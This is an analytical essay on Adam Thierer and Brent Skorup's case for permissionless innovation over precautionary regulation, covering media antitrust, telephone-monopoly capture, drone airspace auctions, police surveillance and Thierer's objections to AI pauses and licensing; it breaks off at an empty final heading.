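# Brent Skorup, Adam Thierer and Permissionless Innovation: Their Case Against Precautionary Regulation and the School's Answer to AI Risk

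## What permissionless innovation means and who Skorup and Thierer are

Under permissionless innovation, people may by default develop and sell new technology without prior approval, and the state intervenes when someone shows serious harm. The main alternative is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. The two approaches differ on whether an innovator must first prove safety or the state must first prove harm. Evidence about a new product is scarce, so whichever side has the burden of proof will often fail to meet it, and the default then determines whether the product is allowed.

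In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) called this "the permission question" and gave the best-known statement of the permissive answer. Brent Skorup, a lawyer who has written with Thierer, has applied similar ideas to media, telecommunications, drones and AI. The book's definitions and exceptions are Thierer's alone, and Skorup may not agree with all of them.

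Both men are former longtime staff of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University in Virginia. Thierer has covered technology policy since 1991 and worked at the Adam Smith Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute before Mercatus. According to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*, he spent twelve years at Mercatus before joining R Street, a Washington think tank, in 2022. He was still a resident senior fellow there in November 2026, when he co-wrote the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Skorup clerked at the Federal Communications Commission and for a House committee. He then directed research at the Information Economy Project, a university center for law and economics, before moving to Mercatus, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Brent Skorup*. He is now a legal fellow in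 the center for constitutional studies at Cato, a libertarian think tank, according to the Cato Institute's *Brent Skorup*.

### What the precautionary principle asks for

The version of the precautionary principle that governments cite most often is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The rule is modest because it applies only above a threshold of harm, requires measures to be cost-effective, and removes one excuse for delay without requiring a ban on anything.

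The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, goes further. Its central sentence, which Thierer (2022) quotes in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. This wording drops both the requirement that the harm be serious and the reference to cost. Under the statement, the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof, and the decision process should be open and democratic and examine the alternatives, including doing nothing.

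Scholars usually call rules of the Rio kind "weak" and rules that shift the burden of proof "strong." Defenders of both start from the idea that waiting for proof is also a choice that harms people. Some damage cannot be undone, and the people who profit from a product are often not the people it injures. Some defenders reserve the principle for risks of ruin, where no later gain can make up for a single bad outcome. On that view, the principle doesn't apply to most products.

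In the book, Thierer defines the precautionary principle in its strong form, as the belief that society should restrict or forbid an innovation unless the innovator first proves that it "will not cause any harm", whether to people or to a culture's norms and traditions. Neither Rio nor Wingspread requires proof of no harm at all, and neither protects traditions. Much of his criticism therefore applies to strict licensing and outright bans, but not to a rule like Rio's, which already requires considering whether a measure is worth its cost. The OECD's *The PP and innovation*, a chapter in a report on the energy transition, also discusses the worry behind his criticism, that precaution can have a "paralysing effect" on decisions, and presents the conflict with innovation as one that governments can at least partly overcome.

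### Thierer's two rules

In *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, a short piece for the robotics site Robohub, Thierer (2014) summarized his work in two general rules, each meant to apply "to the maximum extent possible". He was responding to one proposal for early and frequent legislation on artificial intelligence and another for a federal commission on robotics.

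The first rule is to avoid preemptive regulation of new innovation and to treat innovators as innocent until proven guilty, unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis documents a clear need for immediate restraint. The second is to avoid rigid regimes or agencies built around one technology or sector. Thierer instead wants education, social norms, self-regulation, public pressure and existing law, such as torts, product liability, contracts and property rights. Only the first rule has the benefit-cost exception, so a new agency for a single technology is objectionable in principle even where some advance restraint would be allowed.

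Thierer writes that this is "not an absolutist position", and that advocates of preemptive controls can prevail if they carry the burden of proof. He is less clear about how much proof they need. In one place he asks for a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. A few pages later he wants clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before any restriction. A good forecast could meet the first standard but not the second, and only the first leaves room for his own exceptions.

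### The case for trial and error

The argument for this default starts from the fact that nobody knows beforehand how an untried thing will turn out. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, on whom Thierer's book draws heavily, attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a thing until its safety is certain. Taken literally, the demand forbids everything untried. In a milder form it makes trials more expensive, so people try fewer new things and the dangers they already live with last longer than they need to. The milder form matters more to the argument, because hardly any regulator applies the literal demand. When a drug agency is slow to approve a treatment, for example, patients still face the risk of the untreated disease.

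Thierer's 2022 essay on AI adds an argument about the learning curve. Producers learn from failures in use, improve their designs and cut their costs, so a rule that blocks use also blocks the learning. Rules written in advance therefore guard against problems that never arrive and miss the ones that nobody foresaw. They also tend to stay in force. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once.

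All of this assumes that people can survive errors, notice them fairly soon and trace them to their cause. Asbestos doesn't fit these conditions well, because its cancers appear decades after exposure, and by then the material was widely used in buildings. Wildavsky's reasoning works best for products that fail quickly and locally. It gives little guidance where the first serious failure may leave no chance to learn from it.

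Thierer's next argument is about the losses that regulation causes. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat distinguished the effects of a policy that everyone sees from those that nobody sees, and Thierer applies this distinction to the early internet. Until the early 1990s, the US government barred commercial use of the network. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". Nobody could have listed what the ban was preventing. People could see the size of the loss only after the government lifted the ban and online shops, search engines and social networks appeared.

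That is a good example of an unseen loss, but it was chosen with hindsight. Beforehand, forgone benefits are just as hypothetical as feared harms, yet Thierer counts the benefits while asking for evidence of the harms. He defends this asymmetry with technology's track record, writing that the gains "almost always" outweigh the downsides and that people have adapted well to change. Whether that record is good evidence about a new technology depends on how closely the technology resembles earlier ones.

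The last step in Thierer's argument is that if policy is based on the worst things that might happen, the best things never will. This is too strong as a universal claim, since companies must provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug in the United States, and they still bring new drugs to market. He has better support for the claim that requiring prior approval drives investors away. The book quotes Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, calling health "a painful business to be in" because of regulation, and a venture capitalist who had never backed a company that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration. These remarks are decent evidence of deterrence, but they don't show how many patients gained or lost because of the approval requirement.

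Thierer's alternative to prior approval is also somewhat at odds with his account of the internet's success. He relies on remedies after harm occurs, above all lawsuits. Yet he credits the internet's success partly to Section 230 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. The internet's default was thus more permissive than his general rule, because Congress removed some of the legal remedies for harm as well as the need for prior approval.

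### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Thierer has used Japan's response to the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 to argue that precaution can kill. The figures come from a 2019 study by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. After the accident, Japan's reactors went offline, utilities replaced their output with imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. Households used less power, including for heating, and more people died in very cold weather. The study estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of the population, so the national toll would be higher. That estimate already exceeds the 1,232 deaths the study cited as connected with the evacuation around the plant, which suggests the shutdown killed more people than the accident did.

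The mechanism is plausible and the estimate is serious, but the comparison with the first accident's death toll is harder to interpret. That toll doesn't measure the deaths a shutdown prevented, which depend on the chance of a second accident at reactors that had not yet passed new safety checks. The estimate also leaves out illness from burning more fossil fuel, which would strengthen Thierer's case. Japanese utilities began restarting reactors under new safety rules in 2015, contrary to his suggestion that Japan gave up nuclear power for good.

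Japan had run reactors for decades and closed them after a disaster, so the study measures the effects of withdrawing a familiar technology and provides little evidence about the effects of requiring permission for a new one. It does establish that a safety measure can itself cause deaths and that officials should count them, which is the narrower point Thierer needs. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he makes the larger claim, calling nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that precautionary regulation has eliminated.

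### When Thierer accepts precaution

For the 2016 edition of the book, Thierer added a section on when precaution makes sense, because readers of the first edition had asked him about that more than anything else. It includes a table that sorts harms by five properties. Precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychic, distant or on an unclear timeline, reversible, or trivial. He gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments rightly restrict. He calls this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle", and in *The Precautionary Principle* (2022) he repeats that the vast majority of cases fail its test.

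The book says that a threat that passes this test "could require at least a light version" of precaution, which need not mean a ban. Elsewhere Thierer has called permit systems, like those for aircraft and medicines, somewhat easier to justify than prohibitions, because they still allow for approval. A proposal must also pass a benefit-cost analysis that counts side effects, and officials should try non-regulatory measures first. Families and companies may be as careful as they like, but Thierer objects to imposing their caution on everyone by law.

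He treats technologies that might alter human nature, such as human cloning and genetic modification, as a separate case. He writes that the case for prudence is easier to make for these technologies, even though the harm may be neither immediate nor physical.

It is hard to tell how the five properties combine. The book's running text names four of them, and the fifth, probability, appears only in the table. In the R Street Institute interview Thierer joins all five with "and". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* he joins them with "or" and adds harms "directly threatening to life and limb". He cannot mean the "or" literally, since many tangible harms call for no special law. But he does not always require all five either. In the same essay he accepts precaution for autonomous weapons and allows that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet the test, although wrongful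 profiling is hardly catastrophic in the way a nuclear explosion is.

The choice between "and" and "or" matters a great deal for improbable disasters. Let *p* be the chance that an unrestricted technology causes a disaster, *H* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit people give up under a restriction that would reliably prevent the disaster. On a plain expected-value calculation, the restriction is worth having when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. If *H* is ten thousand times *B*, any chance above one in ten thousand is enough. A harm can therefore pass the benefit-cost test that Thierer recommends but fail his requirement that it be highly probable, a phrase the table does not quantify.

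A floor on probability has some merit, because otherwise anybody can win the argument by imagining a large enough *H*, and estimates of *p* for events without precedent are often little better than guesses. But a floor also makes the rule ignore unlikely catastrophes, however large they are. The condition of immediacy raises a similar difficulty. The dispute over AI and human extinction depends on both conditions, because the event's probability is contested and it has no fixed date. Thierer's table puts harms on an unclear timeline among those for which precaution generally makes no sense. Yet if a harm is irreversible, people have to prevent it before it happens, even if nobody can say when that will be.

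## What Skorup and Thierer wrote together and how Skorup applied the ideas

In 2013, a year before Thierer's book first appeared, he and Skorup published two law-journal articles on the structure of media and technology companies, a field where no lives were at stake. *Uncreative Destruction* (Skorup and Thierer, 2013) argues against acting in advance, as the law professor Tim Wu had proposed, to break up such companies before they could abuse their power. The other article is a history of how companies in the same industries obtained favors from the state.

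### Wu's case for breaking up companies in advance

Wu made his proposal in *The Master Switch* (2010), a history of American information empires. He argued that most public speech travels over privately owned networks and devices, and that the US Constitution stops the government from censoring it but doesn't stop the owners. Hollywood's studios censored their own films for decades. In his view, a company that owns the content, the network and the device has both the means and a motive to shut out rival speakers and inventions. Wu also thought the danger was growing, because all media were moving onto the internet and a company that controlled the internet would control them all. He named Comcast, AT&T, Apple and perhaps Google as candidates for that control.

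Wu's remedy was a Separations Principle. Companies that create information, own the networks or make the devices would each have to stay out of the other two businesses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would block mergers across these lines and split up companies that already crossed them. If the FCC failed to act, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would step in. Wu called the plan constitutional rather than regulatory because he modeled it on the separation of powers in government. He accepted that it would sacrifice some of the benefits of large companies, and he described the present as something like an "informational golden age".

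Wu wanted regulators to act before anything had gone wrong. He thought that antitrust law, which mostly waits for bad conduct, worked well enough for oil and aluminum but not for an industry that carries speech. In a 2011 article that Skorup and Thierer quote, he added that an industry's habits and business models form early, without any public say, and that the industry may be "baked" by the time regulators look at it. This argument from irreversibility is much like the one that defenders of the precautionary principle make about physical harm, and it doesn't require proof that a particular company has already done damage.

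### What Skorup and Thierer replied

Much of the reply is ordinary antitrust economics. A company that blocks a popular product makes its own platform worse, so it usually has a reason to let rivals in. Apple allowed Skype on the iPhone although the calling service competed with Apple's own FaceTime. Wu credited an industry norm against blocking, but Skorup and Thierer point out that the same norm hadn't stopped Apple from blocking other apps, and they think profit explains both decisions better. They also cite Google Maps, which disappeared from the iPhone in the fall of 2012 and returned within months, partly because customers were furious. That example is less reassuring than they suggest, because an unknown start-up wouldn't have millions of users to complain on its behalf, as Google did.

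Their argument about bargaining is better. When a company has invested heavily in something that is worth little without one particular supplier, the supplier can hold out for a higher price, and the company may do best to start making what the supplier sells. Netflix was in this position when it lost the Starz network's films and other studios raised their prices. Netflix, Hulu and Amazon all began producing their own material, which gave them more bargaining power. The Separations Principle would have prevented this and protected the established studios from the newcomers.

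The article relies for wider evidence on a 2007 survey by the economists Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, who reviewed dozens of studies of vertical integration, in which one company combines successive stages of production. They found that integration was in most cases efficient for consumers as well as companies, and that forced separation tended to raise prices. They concluded that competition authorities should have to show harm before attacking an arrangement. These findings are a serious problem for a flat ban. But Wu had already agreed to give up some economic efficiency in return for freer speech, and a survey of economic effects can only measure how much efficiency he would give up.

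Skorup and Thierer then give three cases in which feared giants fell without a breakup:

- **AOL and Time Warner.** When the two companies announced their merger in 2000, critics predicted a corporate "Big Brother". AOL soon had thirty million subscribers paying about $20 a month. The merged company reported a loss of $54 billion by April 2002 and $99 billion by January 2003, and Time Warner spun off AOL in 2009.
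- **News Corp. and DirecTV.** Rupert Murdoch's News Corp. acquired the satellite broadcaster in 2003, and one campaigner called the result a "Digital Death Star". In December 2006 News Corp. agreed to hand DirecTV over to Liberty Media.
- **Smartphones.** Over three years, the market share of Nokia's Symbian software fell from 47 percent to 16 percent, and Microsoft's fell from 12 percent to 1. Google's Android went from nothing to 48 percent in two years.

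In the first case, regulators had made Time Warner carry a competing internet provider and had put conditions on AOL's instant messaging, so it doesn't cleanly test what happens when companies are left alone. Still, the losses were so large that these conditions can hardly have been the main cause. The DirecTV case shows that Murdoch didn't think the combination was worth keeping, but it doesn't show how the combination affected prices while it lasted. The article suggested that Apple and Google might also "wake up in a few years" to find that others had displaced them in smartphones. More than a decade later, the two companies still supplied the software for the great majority of the world's smartphones, so the market's rapid early turnover was a poor guide to what happened once it matured.

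Skorup and Thierer base their argument about the cases on a theory of competition from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose phrase "creative destruction" their title reverses. In this theory, companies compete less by cutting prices than by introducing products that eliminate whole markets. A large market share may be the reward for a company's last invention and a poor guide to who will win with the next one, so a regulator who punishes the winner discourages companies from taking the risk. Wu could accept nearly all of this, but he objects that an integrated company can keep the next inventor from reaching customers, which would stop the process Schumpeter described. The two sides disagree about whether incumbents or the state are more likely to obstruct newcomers.

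The article also explains how hard the principle would be to enforce. The FCC would have to split Apple in two and probably Amazon in three. If Apple's two halves then signed an exclusive five-year contract with each other, little would have changed, so the agency would have to police contracts as well. The court-supervised breakup of AT&T in 1984 produced more than thirty waiver requests a year for eight years, and each took months or years to settle.

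Wu himself had called the federal government's record in radio and television from the 1920s through the 1960s "nothing short of a disgrace". Skorup and Thierer ask why he would give the same government power over the whole information economy. Wu's answer was to use the antitrust agencies as a backup, but Supreme Court decisions in 2004 and 2007 had made it harder to bring antitrust suits over conduct that a regulator already supervises. Giving the FCC that power could therefore prevent the antitrust agencies from serving as a backup.

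Their constitutional objections are weaker. They argue that forced breakups might amount to a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment, and that rules about who may own media restrict speech under the First Amendment even if the rules don't refer to content. For the second point they quote a warning by Justice Owen Roberts in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), but Roberts was dissenting, and the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press. Their prediction of long litigation is more convincing.

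### Capture, and the making of the telephone monopoly

The Bell System, the telephone monopoly that AT&T ran for most of the twentieth century, is the obvious counterexample to the claim that dominant firms fall. Thierer and Skorup (2013) argue in *A History of Cronyism and Capture in the Information Technology Sector* that the monopoly lasted because the state had helped to build it.

They explain this with the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers its regulator to its own advantage. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it, whereas the older view was that regulators correct market failures for the public good. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidize, so every industry has a reason to try to direct that power. The political economist Mancur Olson had already explained why the public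 seldom resists. A subsidy may be worth millions to each company that receives it but cost each taxpayer only a few cents, so the companies are much more likely than taxpayers to organize.

Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. Alfred Kahn, an economist who later deregulated the airlines under President Carter, observed that a commission responsible for an industry's service depends on the existing companies to provide it, and over time comes to equate their health with the public interest. Kahn was a liberal Democrat, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader made similar criticisms, so the theory has never been exclusive to the right. Thierer and Skorup acknowledge that it doesn't explain everything. The political scientist James Q. Wilson objected that the politics of regulation varies with who bears the burden and who benefits.

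Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and hundreds of further patents protected AT&T from competition until near the end of the century. When the patents expired, rivals quickly entered the market, first where AT&T offered no service and then where its service was bad. By 1907 more than 3,000 had done so, and companies outside AT&T's Bell System had 51 percent of local telephone business. AT&T's return on investment had dropped from an average of 46 percent in the late 1800s to 8 percent in 1906.

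Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907. He wanted a single connected system, which he called "universal service", and he was willing to accept regulation in return for protection from competitors. In December 1913, in an agreement with the government known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to stop buying independent telephone companies and to let them connect to its lines. But regulators allowed AT&T to keep buying systems as long as it sold an equal number, so AT&T and the independents swapped networks until each had a territory to itself.

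In August 1918 the federal government took over the telephone industry as a wartime measure and left Vail to manage it. The postmaster general approved rate increases worth about $50 million, of which $42 million went to AT&T. The government also paid the company $13 million to cover losses, though there was no evidence of losses. Congress endorsed the arrangement in 1921, and regulators then guaranteed AT&T stable returns and kept competitors out for about half a century.

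The end of the monopoly left rural telephone companies dependent on subsidies. AT&T had used profits from city customers to keep rural service cheap, and after the 1984 breakup it could no longer afford to. The government eventually replaced this hidden subsidy with a Universal Service Fund, which telephone customers pay for through a charge on their bills. Some rural companies received a guaranteed return of 11.25 percent on their investments, so higher costs brought them more money. One company in Washington State with 14 lines received around $700,000 over three years. When the FCC capped these subsidies in 2012, the industry quickly enlisted members of Congress to fight it.

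The account is convincing about what AT&T gained, but less so about whether the state caused the monopoly. Subscribers to unconnected rival networks could not call one another, which gave officials an honest reason to prefer one network and gave the largest network an advantage that didn't come from the state. It is also awkward for the account that the government ended the monopoly through antitrust law, by separating local service from long distance. Thierer and Skorup mention "the resulting competition" in this article, but in *Uncreative Destruction* they use the same breakup as a warning. They can reply that undoing a monopoly the state has protected is different from splitting up companies that might one day become dangerous, but structural separation still did some good here.

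Skorup and Thierer fear that newer technology companies will follow the same path, this time through tax breaks. Politicians expect something in return for favors and grow used to having informal power over the industry. Skorup and Thierer see such an exchange in the history of broadcasting, where the Radio Act of 1927 gave large stations free licenses and protection from new rivals, and Congress got "a pliant media".

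### What the joint work shares with permissionless innovation

Both articles already contain the burden-of-proof rule that Thierer later applied to technology in general, though neither is about safety. *Uncreative Destruction* would require the authorities to show harm before they interfere with a merger. In the article on cronyism, Thierer and Skorup want every new technology law to expire after 18 months unless legislators renew it, and renewal to depend on "tangible harm or actual market failure" rather than on "conjectural harms and boogeyman scenarios".

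In the articles, Thierer and Skorup also give a reason for this default that is separate from the general argument from trial and error. It rests on what the economist Gordon Tullock called a transitional gains trap. Once a company has received a privilege, it invests and plans on the assumption that the privilege will last, so removing it causes real losses and provokes a fight. Thierer and Skorup conclude that it is best not to grant the privilege in the first place.

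This is a precautionary argument about government, because Skorup and Thierer worry that a bad regulation will become entrenched before anyone can change it, just as Wu worries about a bad industry structure. Their evidence supports them, since AOL's dominance collapsed in a few years while the regulated telephone monopoly lasted for decades. But they chose the cases, and the smartphone market counts against their side of the comparison.

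Evidence that competition regulators acted too early is weak evidence that regulators of dangerous products do the same. High prices and lost choices are reversible and not physical, so by the test in Thierer's later book they are among the easiest cases for permissiveness. A mistaken merger approval can be expensive, but a later breakup can often repair it. The theory of capture applies better to dangerous products, because it concerns the incentives of the regulator and the industry, whatever the kind of harm.

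### Skorup's market in airspace

Skorup applied one of the article's remedies, auctions, to airspace. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that businesses lobbied for radio licenses because the government gave away rights worth millions of dollars, and that selling them to the highest bidder would remove the main reason for lobbying. In 1993, Congress let the FCC auction cellular licenses. Skorup (2019), in *Auctioning Airspace*, proposed a similar approach for air taxis. He expected them to crowd the skies over cities one day, with hundreds of takeoffs and landings an hour at busy sites.

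Regulators were planning a single, central system to coordinate this traffic. Skorup preferred that they mark out air corridors and auction exclusive licenses to use them, as the government does with radio frequencies and offshore wind sites. He argued that exclusive licenses would let holders sell routes to more efficient operators and give investors the certainty they need before paying for expensive equipment. In *Future aviation drones and airspace markets* (2020), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he warned that if officials gave routes away, the routes would go to whoever came first and to "the politically powerful".

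Drones raise a further problem because they fly low over other people's land. In March 2020, Skorup and Connor Haaland proposed that officials lease the airspace above public roads, which many state laws already allow. In a Mercatus Center paper, Skorup explained that using this airspace would avoid most lawsuits by residents for nuisance, trespass or the taking of property. States and cities would help plan the routes and could limit noise and hours and protect privacy. The law would presume a height at which a landowner's rights end and federal control begins. Skorup didn't think the Federal Aviation Administration could do this alone. In the abstract of a 2021 book chapter, which Solum (2022) reprinted in *Skorup on Regulation of Drone Airspace*, he predicted that landowners would resist corridors the agency imposed, and so would state governments, which have a plausible claim to authority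 over low airspace.

Auctioning air corridors comes close to permissionless innovation in one respect, because an official who runs an auction cannot turn an operator down for having an odd business plan or for threatening a favored company. But an operator would still need prior approval, in the form of a license to fly the corridor, though it could buy that license on the open market. Wi-Fi is closer to the ideal, since it uses radio bands that anyone may use without a license.

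The plan is easier to defend as an answer to a question that permissionless innovation leaves open, which is who goes first on a crowded route. Two aircraft cannot be in the same place at once, so "people may fly unless they cause harm" is not a complete rule there. Skorup would rather leave the decision to owners and buyers than to an agency.

The government would still have to decide many things beforehand, including where the corridors run, how many there are and how long a license lasts. Those choices are worth money too, and companies would lobby over them. The radio auctions give reason for caution because, by Thierer and Skorup's own account, they covered only a small part of the spectrum in 2013 and came with unnecessary limits on who could bid and trade. The right to resell a route also doesn't guarantee that a newcomer can buy one, because the holder may prefer to leave it idle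 rather than face a new competitor. Leases reduce this problem because they expire.

### Skorup on AI and surveillance

Skorup wrote a 2024 paper on AI and access to justice with the lawyer Anastasia Boden, and he has given talks on AI and the surveillance state. At Cato he also works on constitutional cases about how the police may use technology, and in one he argued for tighter limits.

That case is *Williamson v. United States*, about long-term, hidden surveillance of a man's home. In November 2025, Cavedon, Skorup and Bondank (2025) supported his request for Supreme Court review in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) courts have usually asked whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". He asked the Court to consider whether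 any deliberate investigation aimed at a home and the ground around it is a search, regardless of the resident's expectation of privacy, and whether continuous secret watching is a search even under the *Katz* test.

The first of these questions matters more for new technology. If protection depends on what people expect, it can shrink as cameras spread and people get used to them. A rule based on what the police do would not change with the equipment. The Supreme Court has since moved toward stronger protection for digital records, holding in *Chatrie v. United States* that the government conducts a search when it collects a person's cellphone location history. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint*, an opinion piece, argues that the same reasoning should apply to automated license-plate cameras, which record the movements of people not suspected of a crime.

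A search warrant is a form of prior approval, because the police must persuade a judge that they have good reason before they search. Skorup therefore supports for the police the kind of rule that permissionless innovation rejects for private inventors. The two positions fit together if the aim is to limit the power of the state, which can arrest and imprison people. In practice, it is harder to separate rules for the police from rules for inventors, because private companies build and sell many of the cameras that the police use. The Fourth Amendment limits what officers may do with the recordings, but it generally doesn't stop a company from making them.

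## How the school answers AI extinction risk, pauses and licensing

State surveillance is also central to Thierer's case against an AI pause, a temporary halt to the development of AI models above some level of capability or computing power. He argues that nobody could enforce a worldwide halt without watching researchers everywhere. Skorup's work on media, airspace and police searches doesn't establish what he thinks about extinction risk, pauses or licensing.

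### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety rules, and to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. This last condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does.

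Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs and for governments to track every sale of the chips used for them. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, describes this as suggesting that the strikes might themselves be nuclear, which goes further than what Yudkowsky wrote.

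In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Others wanted an international regulator. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, for instance, proposed one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Thierer's study responds mostly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because Thierer thinks many current proposals go back to Bostrom's work. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some future invention could devastate civilization unless states become much better at policing and cooperation. He holds that people cannot use trial and error to handle existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones rather than stop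 all invention. His proposed controls range from more careful risk assessment to surveillance.

### Why Thierer thinks a halt would fail

Thierer argues that no major power will give up advanced AI while its rivals may be developing it in secret. A country that stopped would be vulnerable to one that cheated, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a general halt. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, chair of Mercatus, who wrote that the United States has "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead" of its rivals. Government spending was consistent with his argument. US agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in fiscal 2022, 209 percent more than in 2018, and in the month of the open letter Britain was promoting a £900 million plan for AI computing.

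Treaties have often failed even for weapons that are easier to track than software. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. More than thirty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against land mines. In early 2023 the IAEA reported that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing in Libya. Thierer thinks AI would be even harder to control, because code is intangible and computing power has many legitimate uses. He also cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks a worldwide agreement not to build powerful AI would take the kind of diplomacy that usually fails even when the stakes are clear.

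This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause or a pause by a single country. It is weaker against an agreement in which each side pauses only while it can verify that the other has paused. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles on those terms despite deep distrust. Thierer notes that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, though he adds that nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to treaties and how much to the cost of the weapons.

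Whether anyone could verify an AI pause depends largely on hardware. People can do some AI research on home computers, as the study points out, but training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Thierer expects buyers to find ways around export controls on these chips, but he accepts narrowly drawn ones, so he must think computing power can be at least partly controlled.

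### The dangers of enforcement

Even if governments agreed to a halt, somebody would have to check that researchers obeyed it. Thierer argues that inspectors couldn't watch only the dangerous work, because helpful and harmful robots depend on largely the same science. Inspectors would need real-time access to all the work in every country. Researchers who feared losing trade secrets or displeasing officials would drop useful projects, while rogue groups would ignore the rules. Thierer also warns that a body with such powers might become repressive, quoting the writer Maxwell Tabarrok's remark that "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk."

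If no world body had these powers, a few states might enforce the halt themselves. Thierer's example is Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but it also infected computers elsewhere, and by early 2023 inspectors were reporting traces of nearly weapons-grade material at an Iranian site. A similar attack on another country's AI facilities could start a war.

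That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, who accepts the risk of war because he thinks the alternative is worse. It is much weaker against Altman's proposal, since a national agency could license a handful of American companies without spying on the rest of the world. Its strength against the open letter is somewhere in between, because the letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but only a few laboratories could then train anything more powerful than GPT-4.

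Thierer ends the study with a forecast the philosopher Bertrand Russell made in 1951. According to Thierer, Russell predicted that human life would end before 2000 unless the world united under one government with a monopoly on major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. On the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer adds that a world government would have brought existential risks of its own, which Russell "never bothered seriously considering".

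Russell's actual forecast was a little less stark. He listed a third possibility, a return to barbarism after an enormous loss of life, and he made an exception for unforeseeable events. The forecast was still badly wrong, but survival is weak evidence about how large the danger was. If the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year, the chance of getting from 1951 to 2000 without one would have been 0.99<sup>49</sup>, or about 61 percent. The absence of such a war is therefore strong evidence against Russell's near-certainty but very little evidence against a 1 percent yearly risk, which most people would consider intolerable.

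### Lost benefits and the case against licensing

Thierer also argues that a halt would sacrifice useful technologies. An exoskeleton that makes a soldier stronger could help a paralyzed person walk, and the technology behind killer robots could produce robots for health care or risky jobs. He even claims that blocking innovation creates "significant existential risks", because society would lose technologies that reduce other dangers. This fits awkwardly with his complaint in the same study that people use the word "existential" too loosely. Delaying a medical treatment can lead to many deaths, but it affects humanity's survival only if the treatment would have stopped something like an extreme pandemic. The loss also depends on how long the halt lasts, since a six-month pause postpones most benefits by about six months, while a permanent ban gives them up.

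Thierer finished the study before Altman testified in the Senate. He dealt with licensing in separate essays that spring, including one with Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, on the problem with an "FDA for Algorithms". Capture theory suggests that the leading companies would try to steer a licensing agency, and Altman, who proposed licensing, heads one of them. A license is also a fixed cost that OpenAI can absorb much more easily than a start-up can.

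In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) extends the worry to AI rules in general. He thinks regulating too early could decimate small companies and open-source developers, who release their models for others to use and modify. Open-source developers cannot supervise everyone who downloads a model, so a rule that made them responsible for every later use would be very hard to obey.

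Altman addressed part of this criticism by proposing a threshold meant to spare small companies and open-source projects, and at first it probably would. But if the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper. If officials can change it, companies will lobby over where to set it. These are good reasons to expect licensing to be burdensome and imperfect, but they don't establish that it would do more harm than good, which depends on how dangerous the unlicensed models would be.

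### What Thierer offers instead

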